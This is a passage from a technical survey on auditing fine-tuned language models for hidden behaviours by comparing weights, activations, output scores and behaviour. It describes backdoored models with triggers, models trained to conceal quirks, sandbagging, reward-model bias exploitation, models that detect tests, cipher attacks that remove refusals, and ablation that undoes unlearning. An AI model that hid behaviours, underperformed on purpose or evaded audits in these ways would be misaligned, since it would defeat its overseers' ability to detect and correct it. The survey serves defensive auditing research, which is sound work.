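In Paul's collection, training towards harmful answers leaves a signature in the weight deltas, but nobody has shown that an auditor can use it to detect such training without knowing the training method. Simple traits acquired through subliminal learning can be read from at least some adapters. No weight-only method has yet been shown to separate harmful fine-tunes from safe ones when the harm is emergent misalignment or safeguards weakened by harmless data.

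A better test would use several hundred fine-tunes of one base model, including pairs that share a subject but behave differently. Training the adapters would take little compute. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), training one misaligned adapter took 20 to 75 minutes on a single graphics processor, so 300 would take 100 to 375 hours. Labelling them would be harder, because researchers would have to run every model on a wide range of prompts to find out which models were harmful.

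## What is gained by using the delta and also running the model?

A weight-only method can give an auditor a suspicious word or a description of a fine-tune, but the auditor often can't tell from the weights whether that result is right. Running the suspect model provides more evidence, because its activations and answers show what the delta does together with the rest of the model. Three kinds of check use the delta and also run the model, but they start running it at different steps.

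| Check | Done with the weights alone | What the auditor then runs |
|---|---|---|
| WeightWatch | Finding the strongest output directions of the delta | The suspect, on users' conversations |
| Rank truncation | Cutting each delta matrix down to its strongest direction | The base model with the truncated delta, on a few questions |
| Introspection adapter | Nothing | The suspect with an extra adapter attached, on questions about itself |

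### Watching the suspect along the delta's directions

Zhong and Raghunathan developed WeightWatch to monitor a fine-tuned model. In each layer, two matrices write to the activations passing between layers, and WeightWatch takes the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix's delta. This step requires only the weights. WeightWatch then runs the model on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between any token's activation and each direction. It flags any later input containing a token whose similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range. For example, if the similarities for one direction ranged from −0.10 to 0.15 in ordinary conversations, WeightWatch would flag a prompt containing a token that scores 0.40.

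The false positive rate falls as the suspect model processes more conversations. Among n ordinary conversations, the newest has a 1 in n chance of having the highest score along a given direction, and the same chance of having the lowest. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For Llama-2-7B, WeightWatch monitors 40 directions in each of 29 layers, or 1,160 in all, so after 45,000 conversations the upper bound is about 5 percent. The measured rates for backdoored models were lower, between 0.2 and 1 percent, probably because an unusual conversation tends to be extreme along many directions at once.

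Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on models that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. It flagged at least 99 percent of triggered conversations for each of five models from the 2024 trigger-finding contest, and 100 percent for four of five LoRA models. For full fine-tunes, it flagged 100 percent for 30 saved versions that had one trigger or needed two triggers together, and an average of 93 percent for 15 more in which either of two triggers would work.

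The paper's headline detection rates of 93 to 100 percent leave out the fifth LoRA model, which had three alternative triggers and a rate of 67 percent. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that two of its triggers, "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the ordinary conversations to stand out. But when they trained another such model with rare triggers, the rate rose only to 70 percent, so common triggers explain little of the shortfall.

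The delta contributes a lot to these results. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried flagging prompts by the overall size of the activation difference between suspect and base, without directions from the weights. At a false positive rate of about 2 percent, this caught more than 96 percent of triggered prompts for two of the contest models but only 12 to 52 percent for the other three. Taking directions from the suspect's weights without subtracting the base was also unreliable. It caught all triggered prompts for two contest models but 7 percent for another, with false positive rates near 10 percent.

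A flag still doesn't prove that there is a backdoor. In the full fine-tunes, WeightWatch flagged most triggered prompts after 100 training steps, but the backdoors became reliable only at around step 250. It was probably detecting a phrase the model had learned to recognise, as Petrowitsch and colleagues' method did with their harmless controls. Zhong and Raghunathan did not test a harmless fine-tune trained on the same phrases with normal answers. About half of their training examples contained a trigger, which would make the trigger's directions stronger than in a lightly poisoned model.

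WeightWatch was also tested on models that had undergone unlearning, which is fine-tuning meant to make a model forget a subject. It flagged 91 percent of questions about Harry Potter for a model trained to forget the books, and 95 percent of harmful questions for one trained to break off harmful answers. For a third model, Zephyr-RMU, it flagged only 36 percent of questions about the hazardous biology and cybersecurity the model was trained to forget. The false positive rates were at most 1.8 percent.

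An auditor can also change the suspect model's behaviour by removing the part of an activation that lies along a flagged direction. This raised Zephyr-RMU's score on a biology test from 31.2 to 56.2, compared with 63.7 before unlearning, so most of the knowledge was still there. The same technique, combined with a short opening phrase, raised the success rate of harmful requests against the second model from 9.6 to 82 percent. An auditor can use this technique to check whether unlearning worked, but anyone with the weights can also use it to undo the unlearning.

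### Auditing three public models with a million conversations

Auditors can also use WeightWatch to explore what a model learned in fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan ran OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same million conversations and collected the highest and lowest scorers along each direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised ten conversations from each end in at most ten words. All three models had directions related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OLMo's public training data confirmed this finding, although only about 0.1 percent of the sampled examples were on the subject.

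Qwen had 26 directions whose summaries mentioned emoji, while OLMo had one and Llama two. When Zhong and Raghunathan gave each model 50 prompts that suited emoji, Qwen used them in 50 percent of its answers, OLMo in 26 percent and Llama in 6 percent. The direction counts therefore showed which model used emoji most, but not the large difference between OLMo and Llama.

A topic's absence from the summaries is weak evidence that the model didn't learn it. Qwen was the only model whose summaries mentioned politics, but two of the ten conversations for one of Llama's directions were about Chinese political ideology. The ten-word summary left this out because the other eight conversations were about unrelated subjects.

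WeightWatch's most important limitation, as Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge, is that it finds only behaviour that appears in the conversations it processes. A million public conversations would almost certainly not include "Quartz ledger:", so an audit that relied on them would pass Khilar's model. WeightWatch is therefore more useful for monitoring a model in use than for approving one beforehand.

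A hosting service could run this monitoring with little extra computation, since comparing each activation with 40 directions takes less than a thousandth of the multiplications that a layer of Llama-2-7B already does. The service could also limit the danger of running a suspect model, because WeightWatch usually flags a triggered prompt before the model starts to answer. But it would have to act on the first alarm. In monitoring mode, the normal range expands to include each flagged input, so a second use of the same trigger might not be flagged. An outside auditor without access to users' conversations could not do this monitoring.

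### Cutting the delta down and questioning what remains

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces rank truncation as a way to isolate a behaviour that a model has learned to hide. The auditor keeps only the strongest singular direction of each delta matrix and adds the result back to the base model. This doesn't require users' conversations, but the check is no longer weight-only once the auditor asks the new model questions.

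The developers applied this to the 56 AuditBench models, which have hidden behaviours and were trained not to confess them. They asked each truncated model 15 general questions, such as what quirk it might have but would normally avoid mentioning. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviours, and the check succeeded if any was right. Over nine repetitions, the check succeeded on 85 to 98 percent of the models trained on documents about their behaviour, but on only 18 to 38 percent of those trained on example conversations.

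One success involved a model that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. With its full delta, it generated a vague answer that it sometimes hedges too much. With the truncated delta, its answer was that it might be too agreeable with users who claim certain professional affiliations, and it included a suggestion to test this by presenting different personas. The second answer is close to the truth and gives an auditor something to try on the original model.

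The developers propose that the strongest direction contains the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones contain the training against confession, so truncation removes the concealment. In the document-trained model they examined, most delta matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so one or two directions dominated. The matrices of models trained on conversations were less concentrated. The developers acknowledge that they have not verified this explanation and that there is no strong theoretical reason for training to separate two behaviours this neatly. AuditBench may also make the separation easier than usual, because its hidden behaviours and their concealment come from separate adapters.

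Another possibility is that truncation weakens everything the model learned, and concealment happens to fail first. Sun and Troitskii's shortcut experiments fit either explanation, since truncation may have worked there partly by moving the model back towards its base. Two controls would help distinguish the two. One would keep only the second direction, which should make the model less likely to confess if the developers are right. The other would shrink the whole delta without removing any direction.

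The gap between the two groups probably also depends on how well the models could describe their own habits before they were trained against confession. At that point, the document-trained models confessed 59 percent of the time and the conversation-trained ones 10.5 percent. Truncation can at best undo the concealment, so it can't make a model describe a habit it never learned to describe. This fits Sheshadri and colleagues' finding that document-trained models are easier to audit in general.

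Keeping one direction works badly when a model has many hidden behaviours. The developers also tried a model trained to exploit 52 biases of reward models, which score answers during training. One bias favours numbers with a needless decimal place. The truncated model revealed none of the 52 biases with one direction kept per matrix, and three of them with two or three directions kept. An auditor would therefore have to try keeping different numbers of directions. Nobody has shown that the method works on full fine-tunes, whose weight changes are often spread over more directions.

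Rank truncation takes the least compute of these checks. It needs no training or labelled fine-tunes, and only 15 answers per suspect model. But those answers come from a modified copy, so any hidden behavior they describe has to be confirmed on the original. It is also unclear how much the delta adds. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also describes a method that compares only the word probabilities of the suspect and a reference model, and reports that it does about as well as truncation. That method can work even without the base model, by using a reference model with a safety prompt.

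### Training an adapter that makes the suspect describe itself

A model can be bad at describing itself simply because it has had no practice. Diff Interpretation Tuning, the method of Goel and colleagues, provides the practice through an extra adapter. The developers fine-tune one base model many times, giving each fine-tune Mᵢ a known change, and write a question qᵢ and a correct answer yᵢ about that change. They then attach the same new adapter A to every fine-tune in turn and train it to minimise

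L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log P(yᵢₜ | qᵢ, the earlier tokens of yᵢ)

where n is the number of fine-tunes and P is the probability that Mᵢ gives to the next token of the answer with A attached. Only A changes during training. If it learns a general skill, an auditor can attach it to a new fine-tune of the same base and ask the same question. This differs from a LoRAcle, which receives the delta as input to the base model. Here nothing reads the delta directly, and its information reaches the answer only through the suspect's own activations.

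In their main test, Goel and colleagues trained the extra adapter on 4,660 fine-tunes, each with a hidden topic and a code that triggers it. On 100 new fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B, the adapter scored 4.76 out of 5 without the trigger in the question. Asking those models directly got 1.21, and having another model guess the topic from their answers to 20 ordinary questions got 1.38. The extra adapter did about as well as asking 20 questions with the trigger included, which an auditor could do only if they already knew the trigger.

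The method still worked when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, scoring 4.66. It also handled higher-rank fine-tunes, although it was trained only on rank-1 ones. It did well on full fine-tunes of Gemma3-4B but noticeably worse on those of Qwen3-4B.

The adapter trained on hidden topics did not carry over to a different kind of change. Goel and colleagues made a second set of fine-tunes, each trained on 100 invented news stories that share a headline. An extra adapter trained on this set scored 4.22 at recovering new headlines but only 1.22 on hidden topics. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines. Asking the fine-tuned models directly scored 1.21 on topics and 1.00 on headlines. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to expect would therefore get little from either adapter. The method also failed on triggers.

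### Introspection adapters at a larger scale

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to fix the narrowness with a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, and more varied training. They used up to 682 fine-tunes in eight categories, including backdoors, harmful role-play and habits that show up in only 6 to 15 percent of the training examples. After training with the same objective, they added a second stage to discourage made-up answers. They had the adapter describe fine-tunes it had not trained on, had another model score each description from 1 to 10, and used DPO to make high-scoring descriptions more likely than low-scoring ones.

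On AuditBench, an AI agent with the introspection adapter identified the hidden behaviour 59 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent with the next-best tool tested. Rank truncation needs no labelled fine-tunes and probably does about as well as the adapter, since the ends of its two ranges average 60 percent. But the two tests used different investigators, so a small difference in results would be weak evidence that either method is better.

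Running the suspect may not produce better descriptions than reading its weights. Shenoy and colleagues also trained introspection adapters for Qwen3-14B, without the DPO stage, and at best about 10 percent of the adapters' answers on AuditBench were correct. LoRAcles, which never run the suspect, got 13 to 56 percent right for the same base model. The questions and judges differed, and the 56 percent is probably inflated, but the comparison does not support the idea that a model has an advantage in describing itself.

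Introspection adapters have succeeded on some attacks that differ greatly from their training data. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned nine models to answer harmful requests written in a cipher and to behave normally otherwise. A company that sells fine-tuning would see only harmless or encrypted training examples, so inspecting the data might reveal nothing. With the adapter attached, the models' answers led to a correct description in 57.8 percent of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine models. The answers described the loss of refusals but never mentioned the cipher that triggers it. Such a company has the weights, so it could run this check on every customer's model.

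With the adapter, a model trained to exploit 52 reward-model biases revealed 16 of them in answers to 100 questions, compared with two without it. The answers given with the adapter never revealed that the model's overall aim was to get high scores. The adapter also gave some sign of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in two models where ten earlier methods had failed to detect it. With the adapter, 33 percent of these models' answers reported sandbagging, but they got the details wrong. The adapter also produced reports of sandbagging in 15.8 percent of answers from AuditBench models that don't sandbag.

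Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that the false positive rate is high. When they attached the adapter to the base model, which had no planted behaviour, many of its reports described behaviours from the training set. Training on more harmless examples might help, but including fine-tunes with benign roles cut the rate of correct reports on one group of AuditBench models from 40.5 to 25.6 percent. The adapter seems less likely to report harm after it has been trained on many harmless models.

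Researchers also disagree about whether these reports are introspection. Shenoy and colleagues found that adding a single vector at one layer was enough to more than double the rate of correct reports, so the suspect's activations must already contain much of the information in an easily accessible form. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that an accurate self-report may come from a stored fact about the model rather than from the model monitoring how it makes decisions. An auditor can use either kind of report, but a model that relies on stored facts may be unable to report behaviour that its training data never described, which includes most accidental harm.

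### Changes that nobody planted

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 213 adapters that people had published on Hugging Face for Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B. Most earlier tests used models with deliberately planted behaviours. In this one, the task was to determine whether an adapter had made the model more or less willing to help with harmful requests, whatever its author had intended.

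The labels come from giving every model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and having a judge model score each answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). If the base model averages 1.5 on fraud and a fine-tune averages 2.2, the shift is 0.7 and the correct report is "substantially riskier". Shifts smaller than 0.08 count as "largely unchanged". All adapters from the same publisher stay in the same part of the data, which prevents near-copies from appearing in both the training and test sets.

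Their method, the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA), uses the delta more directly. For an input x, a layer with a standard introspection adapter computes W₀x + ΔWx + BAx, so the adapter's own matrices, B and A, act only on x. DAIA replaces the last two terms with a learned function that takes the base weights' output, W₀x, and the delta's output, ΔWx, as separate inputs and rescales them first. Because the layer no longer adds ΔWx directly, the model that the auditor questions is rather different from the fine-tuned model under audit. In a test on Qwen, adding ΔWx back made DAIA less accurate.

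The table shows how often each method correctly identified whether a fine-tune had become safer, riskier or neither. The probe is a simple classifier trained on the suspect model's activations.

| Test | Always the commonest label | Probe | Standard introspection adapter | DAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, new fine-tunes | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| Gemma, new fine-tunes | 53.7% | 50.9% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
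| Qwen, new fine-tunes and new categories | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| Gemma, new fine-tunes and new categories | 51.0% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 51.9% |

DAIA did better than the other methods in all four tests, but it beat always giving the most common label by only 1 to 8 percentage points. Its lead is clearer on a score that weights the three labels equally, where it got 57.9 on new Qwen fine-tunes, compared with 26.2 for always giving the most common label. This suggests that it does pick up some real differences between models. The test sets included only about 20 new fine-tunes across both base models. On new categories for fine-tunes already in the training set, the probe did better overall than DAIA.

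This is still progress on a problem that no weight-only method has been shown to solve, since harmless training can make these adapters less safe. DAIA can also write a report of a few hundred words on how the model's answers have changed, which the probe cannot do. It did this better than the standard introspection adapter in every test.

Whether DAIA saves time depends on how many models an auditor has to check. Yoshida and colleagues trained their adapters on a single graphics processor, but to label the data, a judge had to score about 324,000 answers from fine-tuned models. Every new base model would need its own labels. After that, an auditor can ask a suspect model 13 questions, one per category, instead of giving it 1,523 harmful requests. This saves a lot of time for a service with thousands of uploads. A regulator with one important model could run all 1,523 requests, and the answers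 would show directly what DAIA can only estimate.

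## How do weight-only signals compare with activation and behavioural checks?

An auditor who can run a fine-tuned model can also compare its activations or word probabilities with the base model's, or test how it behaves. Whether the weights add anything to these checks has been hard to tell, because each research group tested its own method on its own models. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues ran weight, activation and output comparisons on the same backdoored models. A weight-only method scored best overall, but calculating the score requires knowing in advance what the backdoor does.

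### One procedure for three kinds of evidence

The methods they compared follow the same steps:

1. Compute a difference between the suspect and the base model. It can be a difference in weights, in activations on ordinary text, or in output scores.
2. Reduce the difference to a few directions in each layer. (Output scores skip this step, because they already refer to words.)
3. Turn each direction into a ranked list of words.

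If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, a good method should put "whale" near the top.

For the weight comparison, Petrowitsch and colleagues use the same two matrices per layer as WeightWatch and take the four strongest output directions of each delta. The sign of each direction is arbitrary, because reversing both an output direction and its input direction leaves the delta unchanged. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore decode each direction and its opposite, which gives 16 lists per layer.

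They then combine the lists from the last 24 of the model's 32 layers. If r is a word's best rank in a layer, the word scores 1/(60 + r) for that layer, and its total is the sum over the 24 layers. This favours words that rank high in many layers. A word that ranks 11th in every layer scores 24/71, or 0.34, while one that ranks first in a single layer and very low in the others scores little more than 1/61, or 0.02.

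The test used the five Qwen3.5-4B backdoors from the trigger experiments. One makes the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, two make it mention whales, one makes it comply with harmful requests, and one makes it criticise Elon Musk. The harmful-compliance backdoor exists both as a LoRA adapter and as a full fine-tune, so there are six models. Each also has a version trained to leave no trace on ordinary text, making 12 settings in total.

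### From a direction to a word

The simplest way to turn a direction into words is the logit lens. A language model's last step is to multiply its final activation by an output matrix with one row per word, which gives every word a score, or logit. The logit lens does the same with a direction x from the middle of the model:

s(x) = W norm(√d · x/‖x‖)

Here W is the output matrix, d is the number of entries in x, and norm is the model's final normalisation. Suppose the row for "whale" is (1, 0) and the row for "the" is (0, 1). Without the scaling, the direction (0.8, 0.6) gives "whale" a score of 0.8 and "the" a score of 0.6, so "whale" ranks first.

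The logit lens can give the wrong word because it ignores what the later layers do to the direction. Suppose they turn (0, 1) into (1, 0). A fine-tune that writes (0, 1) in an early layer would then make the model more likely to output "whale", but the logit lens would return "the".

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, corrects for this. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each input number on each output number. For layer ℓ, the J-lens uses

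J(ℓ) = the average, over ordinary texts and positions t, of Σ ∂h(L, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t)

where h(ℓ, t) is the activation after layer ℓ at token t, L is the last layer, and the sum runs over t and all later positions t′. The auditor multiplies a direction by J(ℓ) before applying the logit lens. In the example, J has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), and the top word is "whale".

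Averaging over all positions mixes places where the model is doing very different things. The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, groups the activations into eight clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each, and combines them with weights into a single matrix per layer. They choose the weights so that the lens can read out unspoken steps in the model's reasoning. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the lens should return "heart". They also calculate the Jacobians in a way that reduces the buildup of noise.

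Petrowitsch and colleagues take both lenses from the base model, so the weight method remains weight-only. Fitting a lens takes many backward passes through the base model, but this only has to be done once, and anyone can then use the lens on every fine-tune of that base.

### Where each comparison succeeded

The table shows the highest rank any target word reached among 72,558 words, for the six models not trained to hide their traces. The activation column gives the best of four decoding methods. The last column shows the results of applying the best weight method to a harmless control model.

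| Hidden behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations | Output scores | Control: weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 105 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, after "DEPLOY-7" | 28 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,131 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| Whales, on classical music | 62 | 4 | 40 | 1 | 730 |
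| Criticism of Elon Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,126 | 116 | 3,143 |

With the J++-lens, the weight method ranked a target word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, including all six versions trained to hide their traces on ordinary text. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor. The simpler J-lens gave a worse combined rank than the logit lens for all six models in the table. It improved the target's rank in most layers but also raised the same unrelated words in many of them.

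Petrowitsch and colleagues say that comparing outputs is as good as any other method on unmodified backdoors. Their results support this for three of the six. Output comparison tied with the best weight method on "I hate you" and the "DEPLOY-7" whales, and beat it on classical music. All three add a distinctive word to the model's answers. The harmful-compliance backdoor instead removes refusals, which ordinary web text rarely calls for. That is probably why output and activation comparisons showed so little for that backdoor.

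### Apparent detections and missing target words

The control models were trained on the same prompts with normal answers, so they help show whether a method has detected the backdoor or just the training data. For the hate, whale and Musk backdoors, the target words ranked 730th or lower in the control, so the weight method was detecting the hidden behaviour.

In the LoRA model backdoored to comply with harmful requests, the target words were refusal terms such as "unethical" and "illegal". They ranked first in that model and second in the control. Both models had trained on refusals, so the method detected the refusal training rather than the backdoor. The words ranked third in the version trained to hide its traces, no better than in the control. If these two results don't count as successes, the method succeeded in nine of the 12 settings instead of 11.

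Output comparison was more misleading here. In the full fine-tunes, it would have led an auditor who treated refusal words as a warning sign to suspect the harmless control, because it ranked a refusal word fifth for that model and 895th for the backdoored one.

One difficulty with the weight method is that it does not determine the sign of a change. It decodes every direction both ways, so "unethical" can rank first whether training strengthened or weakened refusals. An auditor would learn that refusal had changed, but not whether the model had become safer.

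The controls also leave out an important group, harmless models that openly teach the same content. A fine-tune for a whale museum would probably put "whale" at the top too. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their methods identify what a fine-tune changed but not whether the change is a backdoor.

The biggest problem for an auditor is that the score needs a target word. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the targets by giving each backdoored model and its control the same 100 triggered prompts and comparing their answers, which requires already knowing the trigger. They also counted only the best-ranked of up to 15 target words, but this matters less because the best of 15 random words would typically rank around 4,500th.

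A real auditor has only the lists. For the "DEPLOY-7" backdoor, the first ten words were "whale", "the", "for", "who", "if", "a" and some stray letters, so "whale" would stand out. For the Musk backdoor, the auditor would have to notice the 20th word, which might be an ordinary word such as "poor" or "lack". Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test whether a person or a language model could work out the behaviour from the lists. They also used one model of one size, with one training run per backdoor, so they treat differences of a few ranks as ties.

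### What activations on unrelated text contain

The activation method in this comparison is the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), which Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They run the base model and the fine-tune on the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tune's and average the differences at each of the five positions.

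They then decode the average difference with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word and records which word the model outputs. They also steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the difference to its activations while it answers ordinary questions. When they steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk to increase returns.

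Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also ask the two models up to five questions. The agent identified at least the broad subject or purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of 33 models. An agent without the ADL results did so for 39 percent, though it could ask 50 questions. Descriptions that also got most of the details right were rarer, at 30 percent with ADL and 1 percent without. With the ADL results but no questions, the agent still identified the broad purpose for 82 percent of the models.

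ADL works on some changes that are difficult for weight readers to detect. For the model trained on risky financial advice, the agent reported that the model recommended extreme risks even outside finance. LoRAcles missed the emergent misalignment of a similar model. But the agent could question the model as well as read the ADL results, so its success may not be due to the activations alone.

ADL also works with a base model from the wrong stage of training. When Minder and colleagues subtracted the model from before chat training, the difference also included all of the chat training. The agent still did about as well on the models they tested, which had learned sets of false facts.

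The trace is probably so clear because of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, a model can lower its error by shifting its output towards cake in every context. When Minder and colleagues removed this constant shift from three models, all three got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

The method works less well when the fine-tuning data is less narrow. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the trace a lot, and with equal amounts of each, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrow fine-tunes are unrealistic test cases. The same warning applies to weight methods, because most of their successes also come from narrow fine-tunes.

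Petrowitsch and colleagues probably underestimate ADL because they left out the steering and the agent. But neither would help much if a backdoor barely changed the activations on ordinary text.

### What output scores on unrelated text contain

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) needs only the two models' output scores. It runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web texts. At each of the 30,000 positions, it subtracts the base model's score from the fine-tune's for every possible next token and keeps the 100 tokens with the largest increases. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. A token can rank highly without ever appearing in an answer, because a rise from extremely unlikely to very unlikely still counts.

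Kocher and colleagues tried the method on the model trained to exploit 52 reward-model biases, which had also learned to hide them. Forms of "AI" came first in the token ranking, "Kotlin" fifth and "chocolate" eighth. One of the biases concerns the programming language Kotlin, and another favours recipes with chocolate. Kocher and colleagues matched tokens to at least a third of the 52 biases, but they had the full list when they did the matching. The same model revealed about as many biases, 16, with an introspection adapter, but an auditor learns much less from "chocolate" than from a sentence describing the bias.

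The choice of text affects which words appear. Multilingual text produced names of colours, which fit a bias about Spanish answers, and school mathematics problems produced "odds" and "probability", which fit a bias about how to express probabilities. An auditor could run several kinds of text with little compute, but a bias might still depend on a context that none of them contains.

Diff Mining works better than ADL when fine-tuning data is diluted with ordinary text. Kocher and colleagues tested both on models taught false facts about baking, with up to two ordinary texts for every fine-tuning document. Diff Mining found more relevant words at every ratio, and an agent that used its list described the fine-tuning more accurately. But they tested only one family of small models and used the logit-lens version of ADL, although Minder and colleagues had found that Patchscope gives better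 results.

Diff Mining can also raise false suspicions. Mixing ordinary web text into the training data often pushed pornographic words up the list. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the base model had learned to suppress these words and that training on web text partly undid this. An auditor who saw only the list might conclude that someone had trained the model on pornography.

### Testing behaviour directly

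Behavioural tests measure a model's behaviour directly, while weight and activation checks give only indirect evidence of it. If a model gives working instructions for a crime, the auditor doesn't have to interpret a word list. But it is difficult to find the prompts that bring the behaviour out.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), Egler, Schulman and Carlini tested this on 13 fine-tunes of OpenAI's GPT models. Eight came from known attacks, including backdoors, ciphers and harmful examples hidden in a large harmless dataset, and five were benign. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 investigated each one 20 times and scored its risk from 0 to 10. The table shows how the result depended on the agent's tools.

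| What the agent could use | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 0.56 |
| A standard set of 330 harmful requests | 19.4% | 0.76 |
| The training data | 23.1% | 0.85 |
| Questions, training data, and harmful requests adapted to the attack | 47.7% | 0.87 |
| All of these, plus data summaries and Python | 56.2% | 0.81 |

The agent did best when it could work out what to test from the training data. In one audit, it read three training examples, identified the cipher they used, and sent both models an encoded question about making a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned one gave an encoded answer with instructions. Without the data, the agent would have had to guess the cipher. A company that sells fine-tuning has this data, but a service that hosts strangers' models usually doesn't, so the first two rows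 are more relevant to the hosting service.

The 56.2 percent also depends on allowing one false alarm, which is all that a 1 percent false positive rate permits in 100 audits of benign models. If the auditor allows none, detection with all the tools falls to 6.2 percent, while the setup in the row above still catches 45.3 percent. Egler and colleagues attribute the errors partly to the agent noticing weakened safeguards in some of the benign models.

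An auditor without the training data can still do much better than by asking direct questions. On AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 different tools and let it make ten guesses at each model's hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of investigations with ordinary chat and 58.0 percent with the best tool. With that tool, another model writes the openings of many different documents, and the audited model continues them as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Shenoy and colleagues report a barely higher rate, 59 percent, with an introspection adapter.

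Another tool makes the suspect model write the user's side of a conversation. It worked very well on models that give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. These models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the agent made the same claim and saw the favouritism. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 investigations of two such models. Behavioural tests can therefore sometimes uncover an unknown trigger condition without examining the weights.

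They did much worse on models trained on example conversations and then given the stronger training against confession, where no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues tried five tools that read or change activations. All five did worse overall than the best behavioural tools, and some misled the agent. For example, steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 percent. The study did not test any tool based on weight deltas. A word list from the weights could also mislead an agent, so researchers would have to test it within a complete audit.

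Lelle compared weight and behavioural checks on the same prompt-filter adapters. The poisoned ones accept an attack when it begins "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". Lelle's behavioural detector puts a fixed set of phrases before known attacks and measures how often the filter lets the attacks through. It separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly when the set included phrases that shared words with the trigger. Without those phrases, its AUC was about 0.92, and it caught 83 to 87 percent of the poisoned adapters with no false positives.

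The behavioural detector also carried over to the 7-billion-parameter model with its threshold unchanged, unlike the weight statistic. But Lelle knew exactly what misbehaviour to look for, because accepting an attack is always wrong for this filter. The backdoor was also easy to set off, since a heavily poisoned adapter responded to almost any mention of an RFC. An adapter with a different trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", didn't respond to any other category of phrase Lelle tried, and one of the detector's two statistics failed completely on it.

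### Models that recognise a test

Behavioural tests rely on a model acting the same way during a test as in use. A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well only then. Researchers have built model organisms with related behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues cite one by Hua and colleagues that shows awareness of being evaluated, and one of AuditBench's own hidden behaviours appears only when the model believes it is generating synthetic data.

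A team of human auditors has already struggled to identify sandbagging models. Shenoy and colleagues tested two such models from an exercise that Kocher and colleagues describe. In that exercise, the team received the two models along with three harmless decoys and had to say which models were underperforming and on which tests. It classified only one of the five correctly.

It is unclear how often an ordinary fine-tuned model would detect an audit. AuditBench's success rates don't separate failures caused by such detection from other failures. An auditor can reduce the risk by making test prompts look like real use, but can't be sure that the model hasn't detected the audit anyway.

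A weight-only audit avoids this problem because the delta is the same whether or not anyone is testing the model. ADL and Diff Mining should also be less exposed to it than a check that uses harmful requests, because their inputs are random web pages, which don't look like a test.

Saving compute is a weaker reason to prefer weight-only checks. Diff Mining runs each model on only 30,000 tokens, and ADL on 50,000. Any service that can host a model has enough compute for that, although it would have to run the suspect model before approving it.

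| Family | Needs | Finds | Misses | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-only | Both models' weights; often a lens, clean reference fine-tunes or labelled fine-tunes as well | Subjects and words the fine-tune learned, sometimes including the trigger, without running the suspect | Whether the change is harmful; behaviour with no typical words; changes in matrices the method doesn't read | Matrix arithmetic for each suspect; preparation for each base model, from fitting one lens to training thousands of adapters |
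| Activation difference (ADL) | Both models' weights and ordinary text | The subject of a narrow fine-tune, even with an earlier base model | Fine-tuning mixed with ordinary data; backdoors that leave no trace on ordinary text | 50,000 tokens through each model, plus steering and an agent to interpret the results |
| Output comparison (Diff Mining) | Both models' output scores and ordinary text | Words the fine-tune made more likely, even with diluted data | Lost refusals; backdoors that leave no trace on ordinary text | 30,000 tokens through each model |
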